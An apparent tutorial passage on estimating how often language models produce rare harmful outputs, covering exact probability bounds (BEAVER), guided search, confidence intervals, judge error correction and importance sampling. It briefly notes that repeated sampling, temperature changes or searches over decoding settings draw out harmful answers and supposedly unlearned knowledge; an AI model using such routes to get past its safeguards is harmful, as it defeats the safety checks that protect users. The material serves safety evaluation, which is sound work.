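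A single pass can miss some of the probability of even one text. A model can spell the same word with one token or several fragments, and *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) points out that the full probability of a text is the sum over all these spellings. Findings conflict on whether the unusual spellings matter. They could matter for a judge like the one in the swear-word experiment, because a swear word built from fragments wouldn't match a list of single tokens.

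To include more variants with a reasonable amount of computation, Cooper and colleagues use beam search. It builds many continuations in parallel, one token at a time, and after each step keeps only the most probable ones (20 in their experiments). It calculates the exact probability of every continuation it returns, so the total for the near copies among them can't exceed the true probability of a near copy. For one *Gatsby* passage that Llama 2 7B nearly copied about 1% of the time, the near copies found by beam search accounted for 89% of that probability. The search took about as much computation as drawing 20 ordinary samples, and a run of 20 samples contained no near copies.

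Beam search works well here because a memorized passage has most of its probability in a few continuations. Boyd and colleagues tested it on ordinary text, where that isn't so. They gave GPT-2 the beginnings of 100 Wikipedia passages and estimated the probability that a particular token would first appear exactly $K$ tokens later. They compared beam search with importance sampling, which draws samples from an altered distribution and corrects for the alteration by reweighting them. Both methods had the same computing budget:

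| Tokens ahead ($K$) | Median error, beam search | Median error, importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 11% |
| 4 | 82% | 13% |
| 5 | 94% | 14% |

Ordinary text can continue in too many ways for a few beams to cover. In another test, on records of which phone apps people used, Boyd and colleagues raised the temperature so that the model spread its probability more evenly. Beam search's error rose towards 100%, while importance sampling's fell towards zero. On their four smaller datasets, the best method was a hybrid that used beam search for the most likely sequences and importance sampling for the rest. They didn't try the hybrid on GPT-2.

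### Bounding the probability from both sides

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates both a lower and an upper bound on how often a model fails. The upper bound is needed to prove that a model doesn't fail too often, since a lower bound can only prove that it does. The results below come from the November 2026 version of the paper, which first appeared in December 2025.

The program BEAVER stores the outputs it has explored in a token trie, a tree that starts from the empty output and adds one token at each branch. Each point in the tree is therefore a piece of text with a known probability. The tips of the tree make up the frontier. Some tips are finished outputs that the judge has classed as acceptable or bad, and the rest are unresolved. The probabilities of all the tips add up to one.

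Wadhwa and colleagues state their bounds for the probability of an *acceptable* output, and subtracting from one converts them. If the outputs classed as acceptable so far have a total probability of $A$, and those classed as bad have a total of $F$, then

$$F \;\le\; P_{\text{bad}}(c) \;\le\; 1 - A$$

The true probability equals the lower bound if every unresolved tip leads only to acceptable outputs, and the upper bound if every one leads only to bad outputs. The gap between the bounds is the total probability of the unresolved tips.

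At each step, BEAVER picks the most probable unresolved tip. If the text is finished, the judge classifies it. If it is unfinished, BEAVER runs one forward pass and adds a branch for each possible next token. BEAVER stops when no unresolved tip has a probability above a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$, or when it reaches its limit on forward passes. The bounds are valid whenever it stops.

Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model asked to list all the files in a folder. Its answers are shell commands, and an answer is bad if it contains `rm` (which deletes files), `chmod` (which changes permissions) or the location of the system's password file. The tolerance is 0.08.

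| Step | Text picked | Probability | Result | Passes so far | Bounds on the bad-output probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | 1.00 | `ls` 0.60, `echo` 0.15, `cat` 0.05, empty answer 0.03, `rm` 0.12, `chmod` 0.05 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | `ls` | 0.60 | `ls -la` 0.36, finished 0.18, `ls -R` 0.06 | 2 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | `ls -la` | 0.36 | finished 0.30, `ls -la .` 0.06 | 3 | 0 to 1 |
| 4 | `ls -la`, finished | 0.30 | acceptable | 3 | 0 to 0.70 |
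| 5 | `ls`, finished | 0.18 | acceptable | 3 | 0 to 0.52 |
| 6 | `echo` | 0.15 | `echo ~` 0.10, finished 0.05 | 4 | 0 to 0.52 |
| 7 | `rm` | 0.12 | `rm -rf` 0.10, finished 0.02 | 5 | 0 to 0.52 |
| 8 | `echo ~` | 0.10 | finished 0.10 | 6 | 0 to 0.52 |
| 9 | `rm -rf` | 0.10 | `rm -rf /home` 0.09, finished 0.01 | 7 | 0 to 0.52 |
| 10 | `echo ~`, finished | 0.10 | acceptable | 7 | 0 to 0.42 |
| 11 | `rm -rf /home` | 0.09 | finished 0.09 | 8 | 0 to 0.42 |
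| 12 | `rm -rf /home`, finished | 0.09 | bad | 8 | 0.09 to 0.42 |

The remaining tips all have probabilities below 0.08, so the program stops, having shown that the model gives a bad answer between 9% and 42% of the time.

Any answer that starts with `rm` or `chmod` is bad whatever follows, so the judge can class it as bad immediately. This shortcut raises the lower bound to 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17 and saves three passes. It is valid only if nothing the model adds later can make a bad text acceptable. A word list meets this condition, but a judge that assesses meaning might not, since an answer could quote an insult and then condemn it.

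Wadhwa and colleagues prove that, among methods that extend one text per pass, always picking the most probable text reaches a given tolerance in the fewest passes. The number of passes is also limited. Fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ texts of any given length can have a probability above $\varepsilon$, because their probabilities can't add up to more than one. With a tolerance of 0.001 and outputs of up to 32 tokens, BEAVER therefore needs fewer than 32,000 passes, however large the vocabulary. But it may leave outputs with a probability of 0.001 or less unresolved, and these include most rare failures.

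### How many prompts the bounds settle

The experiments covered five open models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters: three Qwen models from Alibaba, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. There were three tasks, each with its own judge:

- **Privacy:** the model completes a person's email address, and the output is bad if it contains a real address from a list of 3,294 taken from the emails of the energy company Enron.
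- **Insecure code:** the model continues a C or C++ program, and the output is bad if it matches a rule for insecure code.
- **Toxicity:** the model finishes a sentence, and the output is bad if a classifier called Detoxify scores any part of it, from the beginning up to some point, at 0.5 or more.

Each task had 300 prompts, which combined requests from existing benchmarks with instructions meant to provoke bad outputs. Wadhwa and colleagues called a prompt risky if its bad-output probability was above 10% and safe otherwise. If the bounds fell on both sides of 10%, the prompt stayed undecided. Adding up the results for all five models gives 1,500 verdicts per task:

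| Task | Longest output | Risky | Safe | Undecided | Undecided with the sampling verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 16 tokens | 768 | 641 | 91 | 96 |
| Insecure code | 32 tokens | 592 | 214 | 694 | 889 |
| Toxicity | 32 tokens | 969 | 218 | 313 | 1,172 |

The baseline, the sampling verifier in the last column, draws outputs at random and adds up the exact probabilities of the different ones. Its bounds are also guaranteed, but drawing the same output again doesn't tighten them. BEAVER proved 1.2 times as many prompts risky on insecure code and 7.6 times as many on toxicity, with fewer passes. On privacy, the two gave nearly the same verdicts, but the sampling verifier needed about 13 times as many passes.

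Those ratios apply only when the goal is certainty. If a very small chance of error is acceptable, ordinary sampling can quickly spot most prompts that fail badly. The budget of 2,500 passes on the toxicity task is enough for about 78 full-length outputs. If half of a prompt's outputs are bad, about 39 of the 78 will be bad, whereas a 10% rate would give about eight. A count near 39 is overwhelming evidence that the prompt is risky, even if the 78 outputs have too little total probability to prove it.

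BEAVER left 46% of the verdicts on insecure code undecided. One reason is that an acceptable answer can take many forms, each with a probability below the tolerance. Lowering the tolerance settles more prompts, but the cost rises quickly. These are the results for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, on the 300 insecure-code prompts:

| Tolerance | Undecided prompts | Average gap between the bounds | Average passes per prompt |
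|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 176 | 0.39 | 219 |
| 0.001 | 143 | 0.25 | 1,161 |
| 0.0001 | 99 | 0.15 | 6,126 |

Each tenfold cut in the tolerance requires about five times as many passes and reduces the gap by less than half. If that trend continued, shrinking the average gap to one in a million would take about 25 more tenfold cuts. BEAVER can therefore show that a model fails on a prompt less than 10% of the time, but for outputs as varied as these it is unlikely to show that a failure is as rare as one in a million.

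Each bound applies to a single prompt, but Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random from a larger pool, so they could also draw statistical conclusions about the whole pool. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the pool's privacy prompts are risky for each of the five models.

### A guaranteed lower bound for rarer failures

Proving a lower bound on the failure rate is easier, because it only requires finding bad outputs and adding up their probabilities. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the same kind of tree as BEAVER but steer towards bad outputs.

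The search is guided by the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. For each prompt, the method collects 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers from a model without safety restrictions. It averages the target model's activations for each group, and the difference between the averages gives a "harmful" direction. The search favors texts that are fairly probable and whose activations point in that direction. When the judge classes a text as bad, the program adds the text's probability to the total.

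The total is a valid lower bound even if the guide is useless, because a poor guide only makes the search miss bad outputs. Like BEAVER's shortcut, the method assumes that a bad text stays bad no matter what follows.

One test used Llama-3.2-3B and a request about making an explosive. At a temperature of 1 and with a budget of 1,000 tokens, the search proved that the probability of a bad output was at least $4 \times 10^{-7}$, or about one in 2.4 million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no bad outputs, which gave a 95% confidence interval with an upper limit of 5%.

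For Microsoft's Phi-4 and a similar request, the lower bound was only about $2 \times 10^{-14}$. If all 2.5 billion of ChatGPT's daily messages were this request, a failure that rare would happen about once in 50 years. The true rate could be much higher, but a bound this low adds little because we already knew that the softmax gives every output a nonzero probability.

Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of this method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts from each of two tasks, using two models. Of the 200 pairs of prompt and model, the guided search proved 51 risky and BEAVER proved 92. But the comparison used the same 10% threshold, and checking the most probable outputs first is usually the quickest way to prove that a failure rate is above 10%. The comparison doesn't show which method would find more of the total probability of failure when failures are as rare as one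 in a million, which is the kind of case Nazeri and colleagues designed their method for.

### Where exact calculation stops

These methods work best on short outputs, because the number of likely texts grows with length, leaving more of the probability unresolved. Thirty-two tokens is about one or two sentences, while working instructions for a crime could be pages long.

Wadhwa and colleagues partly got around this with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. They sampled 50 chains for each prompt and calculated bounds only for the short answer that follows each chain. The result often depended on the chain. With one of the two models, a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, seven of ten toxicity prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others. The bounds are exact for each sampled chain, but the risk across all chains is still a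 statistical estimate.

The calculation also needs the model's full next-token probabilities. Anyone can get these by running an open model, and developers can get them for their own models, but outside researchers usually can't get them for a model they reach only through a company's interface. Even an open model can give slightly different probabilities from run to run. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the same calculation for Qwen3-4B, between three and six of the 300 verdicts changed.

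A bound holds only for the decoding settings used to calculate it. The main BEAVER results are for a temperature of 1 with no tokens removed, but many services use a lower temperature or discard unlikely tokens. BEAVER can calculate new bounds for these settings, often with less computation. For Qwen3-4B on insecure code, using a temperature of 0.7 and discarding unlikely tokens reduced the number of undecided prompts from 144 to 9 and hardly changed the number of risky prompts. When the model always picked the most likely token, no prompts were undecided and the number of risky prompts fell from 103 to 85.

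An exact calculation does not correct the judge's mistakes. In an earlier set of toxicity tests, raising the Detoxify cut-off from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of prompts that were provably risky for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201 out of 318. Word lists can be even cruder. In one of Nazeri and colleagues' tests, the request was about breaking into a neighbor's Wi-Fi, and the judge checked for the names of three software tools. One answer warned that hacking is illegal and then named one of the tools, a general-purpose networking package, so the judge classed it as harmful.

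## Counting bad outputs in ordinary samples

Most outputs are too long for exact calculation, and the simplest alternative is to sample and count. Draw $n$ outputs for a prompt, let the judge classify each one, and divide the number of bad outputs $k$ by the number of samples:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{k}{n}$$

This estimate is correct on average, and it requires no access to the model's token probabilities. If the true bad-output probability is $p$, the standard error is

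$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For rare failures, what matters is the size of this error compared with $p$. An error of 0.01 percentage points is negligible if the true rate is 5%, but it is as large as the rate itself if the model fails once in 10,000 outputs. Dividing by $p$ gives the relative error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

Since $np$ is the expected number of bad outputs in the sample, precision depends on how many bad outputs turn up:

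| Expected number of bad outputs | Relative error | Samples needed if $p$ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10,000 |
| 4 | 50% | 40,000 |
| 25 | 20% | 250,000 |
| 100 | 10% | 1,000,000 |

For a failure rate of one in a million, a 10% relative error would take 100 million samples.

### Intervals for small counts

Suppose 10 of 10,000 outputs are bad, so the estimated rate is 0.1%. The textbook 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 0.038% to 0.162%. This formula relies on the count following a symmetric bell curve, and small counts of bad outputs don't. With one bad output the interval would extend below zero, and with none it would have no width.

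The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead. Its lower limit is the rate at which 10 or more bad outputs would turn up only 2.5% of the time. Its upper limit is the rate at which 10 or fewer would turn up only 2.5% of the time. For 10 in 10,000 the limits are 0.048% and 0.184%, so the true rate could plausibly be half the estimate or nearly twice it. (Angell and colleagues use the same example in a footnote, but a misprint there puts the upper limit at 0.018%, below the estimate itself.)

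| Bad outputs in 10,000 | Estimate | 95% Clopper–Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.037% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.00025% to 0.056% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.048% to 0.184% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.8% to 1.2% |

When none of $n$ samples is bad, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about $3/n$ on the rate of bad outputs, $p$, with 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of $n$ clean samples, $(1-p)^n$, is about 5%. After 10,000 clean samples, the limit is 0.03%. (The table has 0.037% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.) Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes three million clean samples.

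### Many answers to few prompts

These formulas assume independent samples. Repeated answers to the same prompt are independent for estimating how often the model fails on that prompt, but not for estimating its average failure rate over many prompts.

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 always produces a bad output and the rest never do, so the average rate is 0.1%. A tester who picks 100 prompts at random has a 90% chance of missing the risky ones. If that happens, sampling 100 answers to each prompt gives 10,000 answers that are all fine. Applying the rule of three to 10,000 samples would then put the average rate below 0.03%, although the true rate is 0.1%. The test included only 100 independent draws from the pool of prompts, so it can only support an upper limit of about 3%.

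Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the uncertainty into two parts. With $N$ prompts and $K$ answers to each, the variance of the estimated average is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\operatorname{Var}\left[P_{\text{bad}}(c)\right] + \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[P_{\text{bad}}(c)\,(1-P_{\text{bad}}(c))\right]}{K}\right)$$

Part of the uncertainty in a measured rate of bad outputs comes from which prompts are in the test, and the rest comes from the randomness of the answers. Sampling more answers per prompt reduces only the uncertainty from randomness.

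If one prompt in 1,000 in a large pool fails 10% of the time and the rest never fail, the average failure rate is 0.01%. Sampling 100 answers to each of 100 prompts gives a standard error of 0.033%, over three times the 0.010% that the simple formula gives for 10,000 outputs. Unlimited answers to the same 100 prompts would reduce the standard error only to 0.032%. One answer to each of 10,000 different prompts would reduce it to 0.010%.

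The same penalty can be written as a "design effect" of $1 + \rho(K-1)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between two answers to the same prompt. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses this formula from survey research to argue for analyzing results by question. In the example, $\rho$ is about 0.1 and the design effect is about 11, so the 10,000 answers estimate the rate about as precisely as 920 answers to separate prompts would.

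A simple way to get an honest interval is to resample by prompt:

1. Calculate the fraction of bad outputs for each prompt.
2. Draw $N$ prompts at random from the $N$ in the test, allowing repeats, and average their fractions.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that covers the middle 95% of the averages.

Miller instead proposes treating each prompt's fraction as a single data point and calculating the standard error from those. If the prompts come in related groups, such as several rewordings of one request, the group should be the unit. In one of Miller's examples, a reading test with several questions about each passage, grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error.

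Resampling can't reveal a risky prompt that the test missed. If no outputs were bad, every resample gives zero, and the rule of three applied to the number of prompts is a better guide. Resampling also works poorly with few prompts. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as a standard minimum for similar methods. For smaller tests, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a model in which each group has its own failure rate, drawn from a shared distribution. It also notes that Clopper–Pearson intervals don't account for grouping.

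Two training methods are easier to compare if both models are tested on the same prompts. For each prompt, the tester can take the difference between the two models' fractions of bad outputs, then resample these differences. If the fractions have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the estimated difference. None of this applies to a claim about one fixed list of prompts, since the choice of prompts then adds no uncertainty.

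### What repeated sampling finds

In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) objected that most evaluations used greedy decoding (a temperature of 0), which gives only one answer per prompt. In one test, they used a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The model appeared to have forgotten them under greedy decoding, but it gave some correct answers under random sampling. For 38% of the questions, the upper bound on the probability of a correct answer was above 10%. The actual probabilities may have been lower, but the greedy result can't be treated as a guarantee that the model had forgotten the books.

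They also tested three models on 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench, sampling 1,024 answers per request. They plotted one request for each model, and in these examples the sampled answers were more toxic on average than the greedy answer.

For a yes-or-no judge, their bound is the upper limit of a one-sided Clopper–Pearson interval. At 95% confidence, 1,024 clean answers give a limit of 0.29%. For a judge that gives graded scores, they use a bound that holds for every threshold at once. The probability of scoring above a threshold is at most the observed share plus

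$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of error. With 1,024 samples and $\alpha$ = 5%, this margin is 3.8 percentage points, even if no answer scored above the threshold. Shrinking it to 0.1 points would take 1.5 million samples, while 3,000 clean samples give a limit of 0.1% with the yes-or-no bound. For rare failures it is therefore much better to fix one threshold in advance.

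Each of these bounds covers one prompt. With 95% bounds for 100 prompts, up to five will be too low on average.

Angell and colleagues went further. Their 10,000-sample test, described earlier for Llama-3.1-8B, covered five models at a temperature of 1, and none of the 313 requests used a jailbreak. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer:

| Model | Greedy decoding | 10,000 samples per request |
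|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling clearly separates four of the models that look almost equally safe under greedy decoding, where they differ by four requests or fewer. Llama-3.1-8B initially gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it had given them to more requests.

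The right-hand column shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, not the rate of harmful answers. A request counts the same whether one of its answers was harmful or half of them were, and the share can only grow as more answers are sampled. The share is also very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 on average, those mistakes alone would result in at least one flag for 63% of requests.

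The Olmo result suggests the judge did much better than that, at least on Olmo's answers. About 82% of requests had no flags in 10,000 samples, which would be unlikely if the judge wrongly flagged more than about two answers in 100,000. But another model's answers may be harder to classify, so the size of the gaps between models is less certain than the finding that sampling one answer per request misses most of the risk.

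### Temperature and truncated sampling

The probability of a bad output depends on both the model and its decoding settings. For example, sampling at temperature $\tau$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one.

In the toy example from the start, changing the temperature changes the swear word's probability as a first token:

| Temperature | Probability of the swear word |
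|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79% |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.0002% |
| 0 | 0 |

Testing this model at a temperature of 0.5 would make the swear word look about 500 times rarer than it is for users at a temperature of 1.

Lowering the temperature can make a model give harmful answers more often. If a model gives a harmful answer to some request 60% of the time, and that answer starts with its most likely token, a temperature of 0 can make it give that answer every time. The average rate over prompts can rise or fall. In Miller's example, the average score on a true-or-false test is 67% at a temperature of 1 and 75% at 0. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

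Truncated sampling discards unlikely tokens before each draw. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 95%. In the toy example, top-p sampling at 95% removes the swear word at both positions, and the bad-output probability falls from 0.505% to zero. But truncation blocks only outputs that contain an unlikely token. If a model starts with a refusal 94% of the time and with "Sure" the other 6%, the same setting keeps both, and the harmful answers that follow "Sure" remain possible.

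Tests should use the same settings as the deployed service. If users can change the settings, the test should include the riskiest ones available to them. Angell and colleagues cite earlier work in which searching over decoding settings was enough to get models to answer unsafe requests.

### When the judge is wrong

So far a bad output has been whatever the judge flags. For a word list or a reward threshold, that can be the whole definition. But if the judge is a stand-in for something else, such as the verdict of careful human reviewers, it can make mistakes. Let $p$ now be the true rate according to those reviewers. The detection rate $d$ is the share of bad outputs that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. The observed rate is then

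$$q = p\,d + (1-p)\,f$$

If the true rate $p$ is 0.01%, the false positive rate $f$ is 0.1% and the judge catches every bad output, the observed rate is 0.01% + 0.09999%, or about 0.11%. This is about eleven times the true rate, and only about one in eleven flagged outputs is bad. Missed detections change the observed rate much less, since a judge that missed 10% of the bad outputs would lower it by only 0.001 percentage points.

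False alarms can also make a real improvement look smaller. Suppose a new training method cuts the true rate fivefold, from 0.01% to 0.002%. With the same judge, the observed rate falls by only about 7%, from 0.110% to 0.102%.

The same problem occurs in content moderation. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. A language model labels the content, using prompts designed mainly to keep false alarms low while meeting a minimum detection rate.

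### Correcting the observed rate

If $d$ and $f$ are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{d - f}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges. They estimate $d$ and $f$ from outputs that people have labeled, and they include the uncertainty of those estimates in the final variance, which is approximately

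$$\frac{1}{(d-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + p^2\,\frac{d(1-d)}{m_1}\right]$$

Here $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of harmless and bad outputs that people labeled. Sampling more outputs shrinks the first term, but only more human labels shrink the second.

When failures are rare, the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, the observed rate and the false-alarm rate. Suppose the true rate $p$ is 0.01%, the false-alarm rate $f$ is 0.1% and the detection rate $d$ is 90%, so that the observed rate is 0.109%. If $f$ is estimated from 10,000 outputs that people have labeled harmless, the judge should flag about 10 of them, but chance could easily make it 8 or 12. A count of 8 would give a corrected rate of 0.032%, about three times the true rate, and a count of 12 would give −0.012%, which is impossible. Reducing the relative error to 10% would take about 12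 million human labels, compared with one million if people labeled random outputs and ignored the judge.

Lee and colleagues work out when correcting a judge's verdicts with human labels gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate than using the same number of labels alone, assuming unlimited judge verdicts. For rare failures, this requires the true failure rate to be at least slightly higher than the judge's false-alarm rate. If a judge is right 99% of the time on both good and bad outputs, human labels alone are more precise for any failure rate below about 1%.

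Several papers from 2026 try to get more out of a limited number of labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar et al., 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, while restricting the error rates to a range that the human labels make plausible. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when outputs were also grouped by the judge's confidence. A 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 43% more labels, which is useful but far too little for the example above. By the paper's analysis, when the failure rate is 0.01%, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate $f$ biases the result about 10,000 times as much as an equal error in $d$.

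Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, address the simpler question of whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit. Their test is stricter when there are few human labels, to allow for uncertainty about the judge. They warn that its normal approximations may be less accurate for rare failures and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds as a possible fix.

Comparisons between models can also be wrong because a judge may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's. Suppose two training methods both have a true rate of 0.01%, but the second leads to a style of answer that raises the judge's false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.15%. If the tester measures the judge's errors on the first model and reuses them for the second, the second model's corrected rate will be 0.066%, nearly seven times the true rate.

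Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which a judge's error rates differed between two models answering biology questions. The judge could tell one model's right answers from its wrong ones fairly well, but was close to guessing on the other's. Using one set of error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's errors separately for each model before relying on a shared correction.

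### Checking flagged outputs by hand

For rare failures, it is usually better to have people check every output that the judge flags. In a million outputs with the same rates as before, about 100 are bad, and the judge flags 90 of them along with 1,000 harmless ones. Reviewers need to read only 1,090 outputs, and if they make no mistakes they confirm 90. The estimate is 0.009%, with a relative error of about 11%. Having people label all million outputs would give similar precision.

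This removes the false alarms but does not recover the misses, so it measures $p\,d$ instead of $p$. If $d$ is 90%, the difference is small, but $d$ is hard to measure on naturally occurring failures. The 10 missed outputs are among nearly 999,000 unflagged ones, so a random check of 1,000 of those would have a 99% chance of finding none. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on missed outputs would then be about 3,000, over 30 times the number confirmed.

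A better check would concentrate on the unflagged outputs most likely to be bad, such as those that scored just below the judge's threshold. Pinterest's system similarly picks items more often if they have many views or a high risk score. It then weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection, which keeps the estimate correct on average. The resulting samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone.

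Relying too heavily on the risk score when choosing samples can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderate use of the score made the confidence interval 46% narrower than sampling by views alone, but very heavy use made it 2.9 times as wide as with moderate use. When the selection is very uneven, a few violations with low risk scores get huge weights and dominate the estimate.

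Reviewers also make mistakes, and they are more likely to miss a positive when positives are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) studied this effect on a medical labeling platform. It recommends adjusting the share of positives among the practice cases on which labelers get feedback, and asking labelers for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Screening by the judge also helps, because it raises the share of bad outputs among those reviewers see from 0.01% to about 8%. But some harmful answers look harmless to both the judge and the reviewers, so rechecking won't add them to the count.

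## Sampling from a worse model and reweighting

Measuring a one-in-10,000 failure rate to within 10% takes a million ordinary samples, and all but about 100 of them are harmless. Importance sampling wastes far fewer samples by drawing outputs from a proposal model, which produces bad outputs more often than the target model whose failure rate we want to measure. Each bad output then counts as only a fraction of a failure, to correct for the proposal model's higher rate.

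That fraction is the importance weight, the target model's probability of the output divided by the proposal model's:

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x \mid c)}{q(x \mid c)}$$

If the target model gives an insult a probability of 0.0001 and the proposal model gives it 0.5, each insult in the sample counts as 0.0002 of a failure. Each probability takes only one pass over the finished text. With $n$ outputs from the proposal model, the estimate is

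$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\, h(x_i; c)$$

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages out to the true bad-output probability. The proposal model's probabilities cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[w(x)\, h(x; c)\right] = \sum_x q(x \mid c)\, \frac{p(x \mid c)}{q(x \mid c)}\, h(x; c) = \sum_x p(x \mid c)\, h(x; c) = P_{\text{bad}}(c)$$

The cancellation requires the proposal model to give nonzero probability to every bad output that the target model can produce. If it gives any of them zero probability, the sum omits that output, and the estimate is too low on average no matter how many samples we draw.

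### The ideal proposal

An unbiased estimate isn't much use if it varies wildly from run to run. Its variance is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{x:\, h(x;c)=1} \frac{p(x \mid c)^2}{q(x \mid c)} - P_{\text{bad}}(c)^2\right]$$

The variance is smallest when the proposal is the target model restricted to its bad outputs:

$$q^*(x \mid c) = \frac{p(x \mid c)\, h(x; c)}{P_{\text{bad}}(c)}$$

Every output from this proposal is bad and has weight $p/q^* = P_{\text{bad}}(c)$. The variance is therefore zero, and a single sample gives the exact answer. But writing down $q^*$ requires knowing $P_{\text{bad}}(c)$, which is the number we are trying to estimate. We could sample from $q^*$ without knowing it by drawing from the target model until a bad output appears, but for a one-in-10,000 failure that takes 10,000 draws on average.

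A proposal only has to be close to the ideal one to be useful. Suppose the target model has two bad outputs, A with a probability of 0.00008 and B with a probability of 0.00002, so its bad-output probability is 0.0001. The ideal proposal would produce A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. A proposal that produces A 40% of the time, B 10% of the time and something harmless otherwise gives both bad outputs a weight of 0.0002. With 500 samples, about 250 are bad, and the estimate has a relative error of about 4.5%. Ordinary sampling would need five million samples to get the same error.

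### When the weights fail

Now suppose the proposal model still produces A 40% of the time but produces B with a probability of only 0.0001. The weight of A is still 0.0002, but the weight of B is 0.2. In a run of 500 samples, the 200 or so A's add about 0.00008 to the estimate, and each B adds another 0.0004:

| Number of B's in the run | Share of runs | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | about 0.00008 |
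| One | 4.8% | about 0.00048 |
| Two or more | 0.1% | about 0.00088 or more |

The average over all runs is still 0.0001, but most runs give an estimate that is 20% too low, and roughly one in twenty gives almost five times the true value. If the target model's probabilities for A and B were swapped, making B the common failure, 95% of runs would give about 0.00002, a fifth of the true value.

A typical sample contains no B, so the tester sees only the variation in the number of A's and would calculate a standard error of about 0.000004. The true standard error is about 0.00009, but the tester couldn't tell this from the sample.

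The effective sample size, a common check on the weights, fails in the same way because it reveals the problem only in runs that happen to include a B. It is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which gives the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative. For the bad outputs, it is about 200 when the run has no B's, which looks excellent, and about 1.4 when the run has one.

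So a good proposal should produce many bad outputs and, as Yang and colleagues put it, raise the probability of every kind of failure by a similar factor. Keeping the factors similar gets harder as outputs get longer, because an output's weight is the product of the ratios of the target model's probability to the proposal model's for each token. If the target model gives each of 200 tokens a probability just 5% higher than the proposal model does, the weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000.

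### The self-normalized form

Sometimes we know the weights only up to a constant factor. The self-normalized form of the estimate still works, because it divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of samples, and the unknown factor cancels:

$$\frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\, h(x_i; c)}{\sum_i w(x_i)}$$

The self-normalized estimate is slightly biased, though the bias shrinks as the sample grows. It also needs harmless outputs in the sample. With the ideal proposal, every output is bad, so the estimate is 1 whatever the true probability is.

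This method is more useful for describing failures than for counting them. For example, to estimate what share of a model's failures are threats, we can add up the weights of the threats and divide by the total weight of all the bad outputs. But in the example above, we would conclude from most runs that all failures are A, when a fifth of them are B.

### A steered model as the proposal

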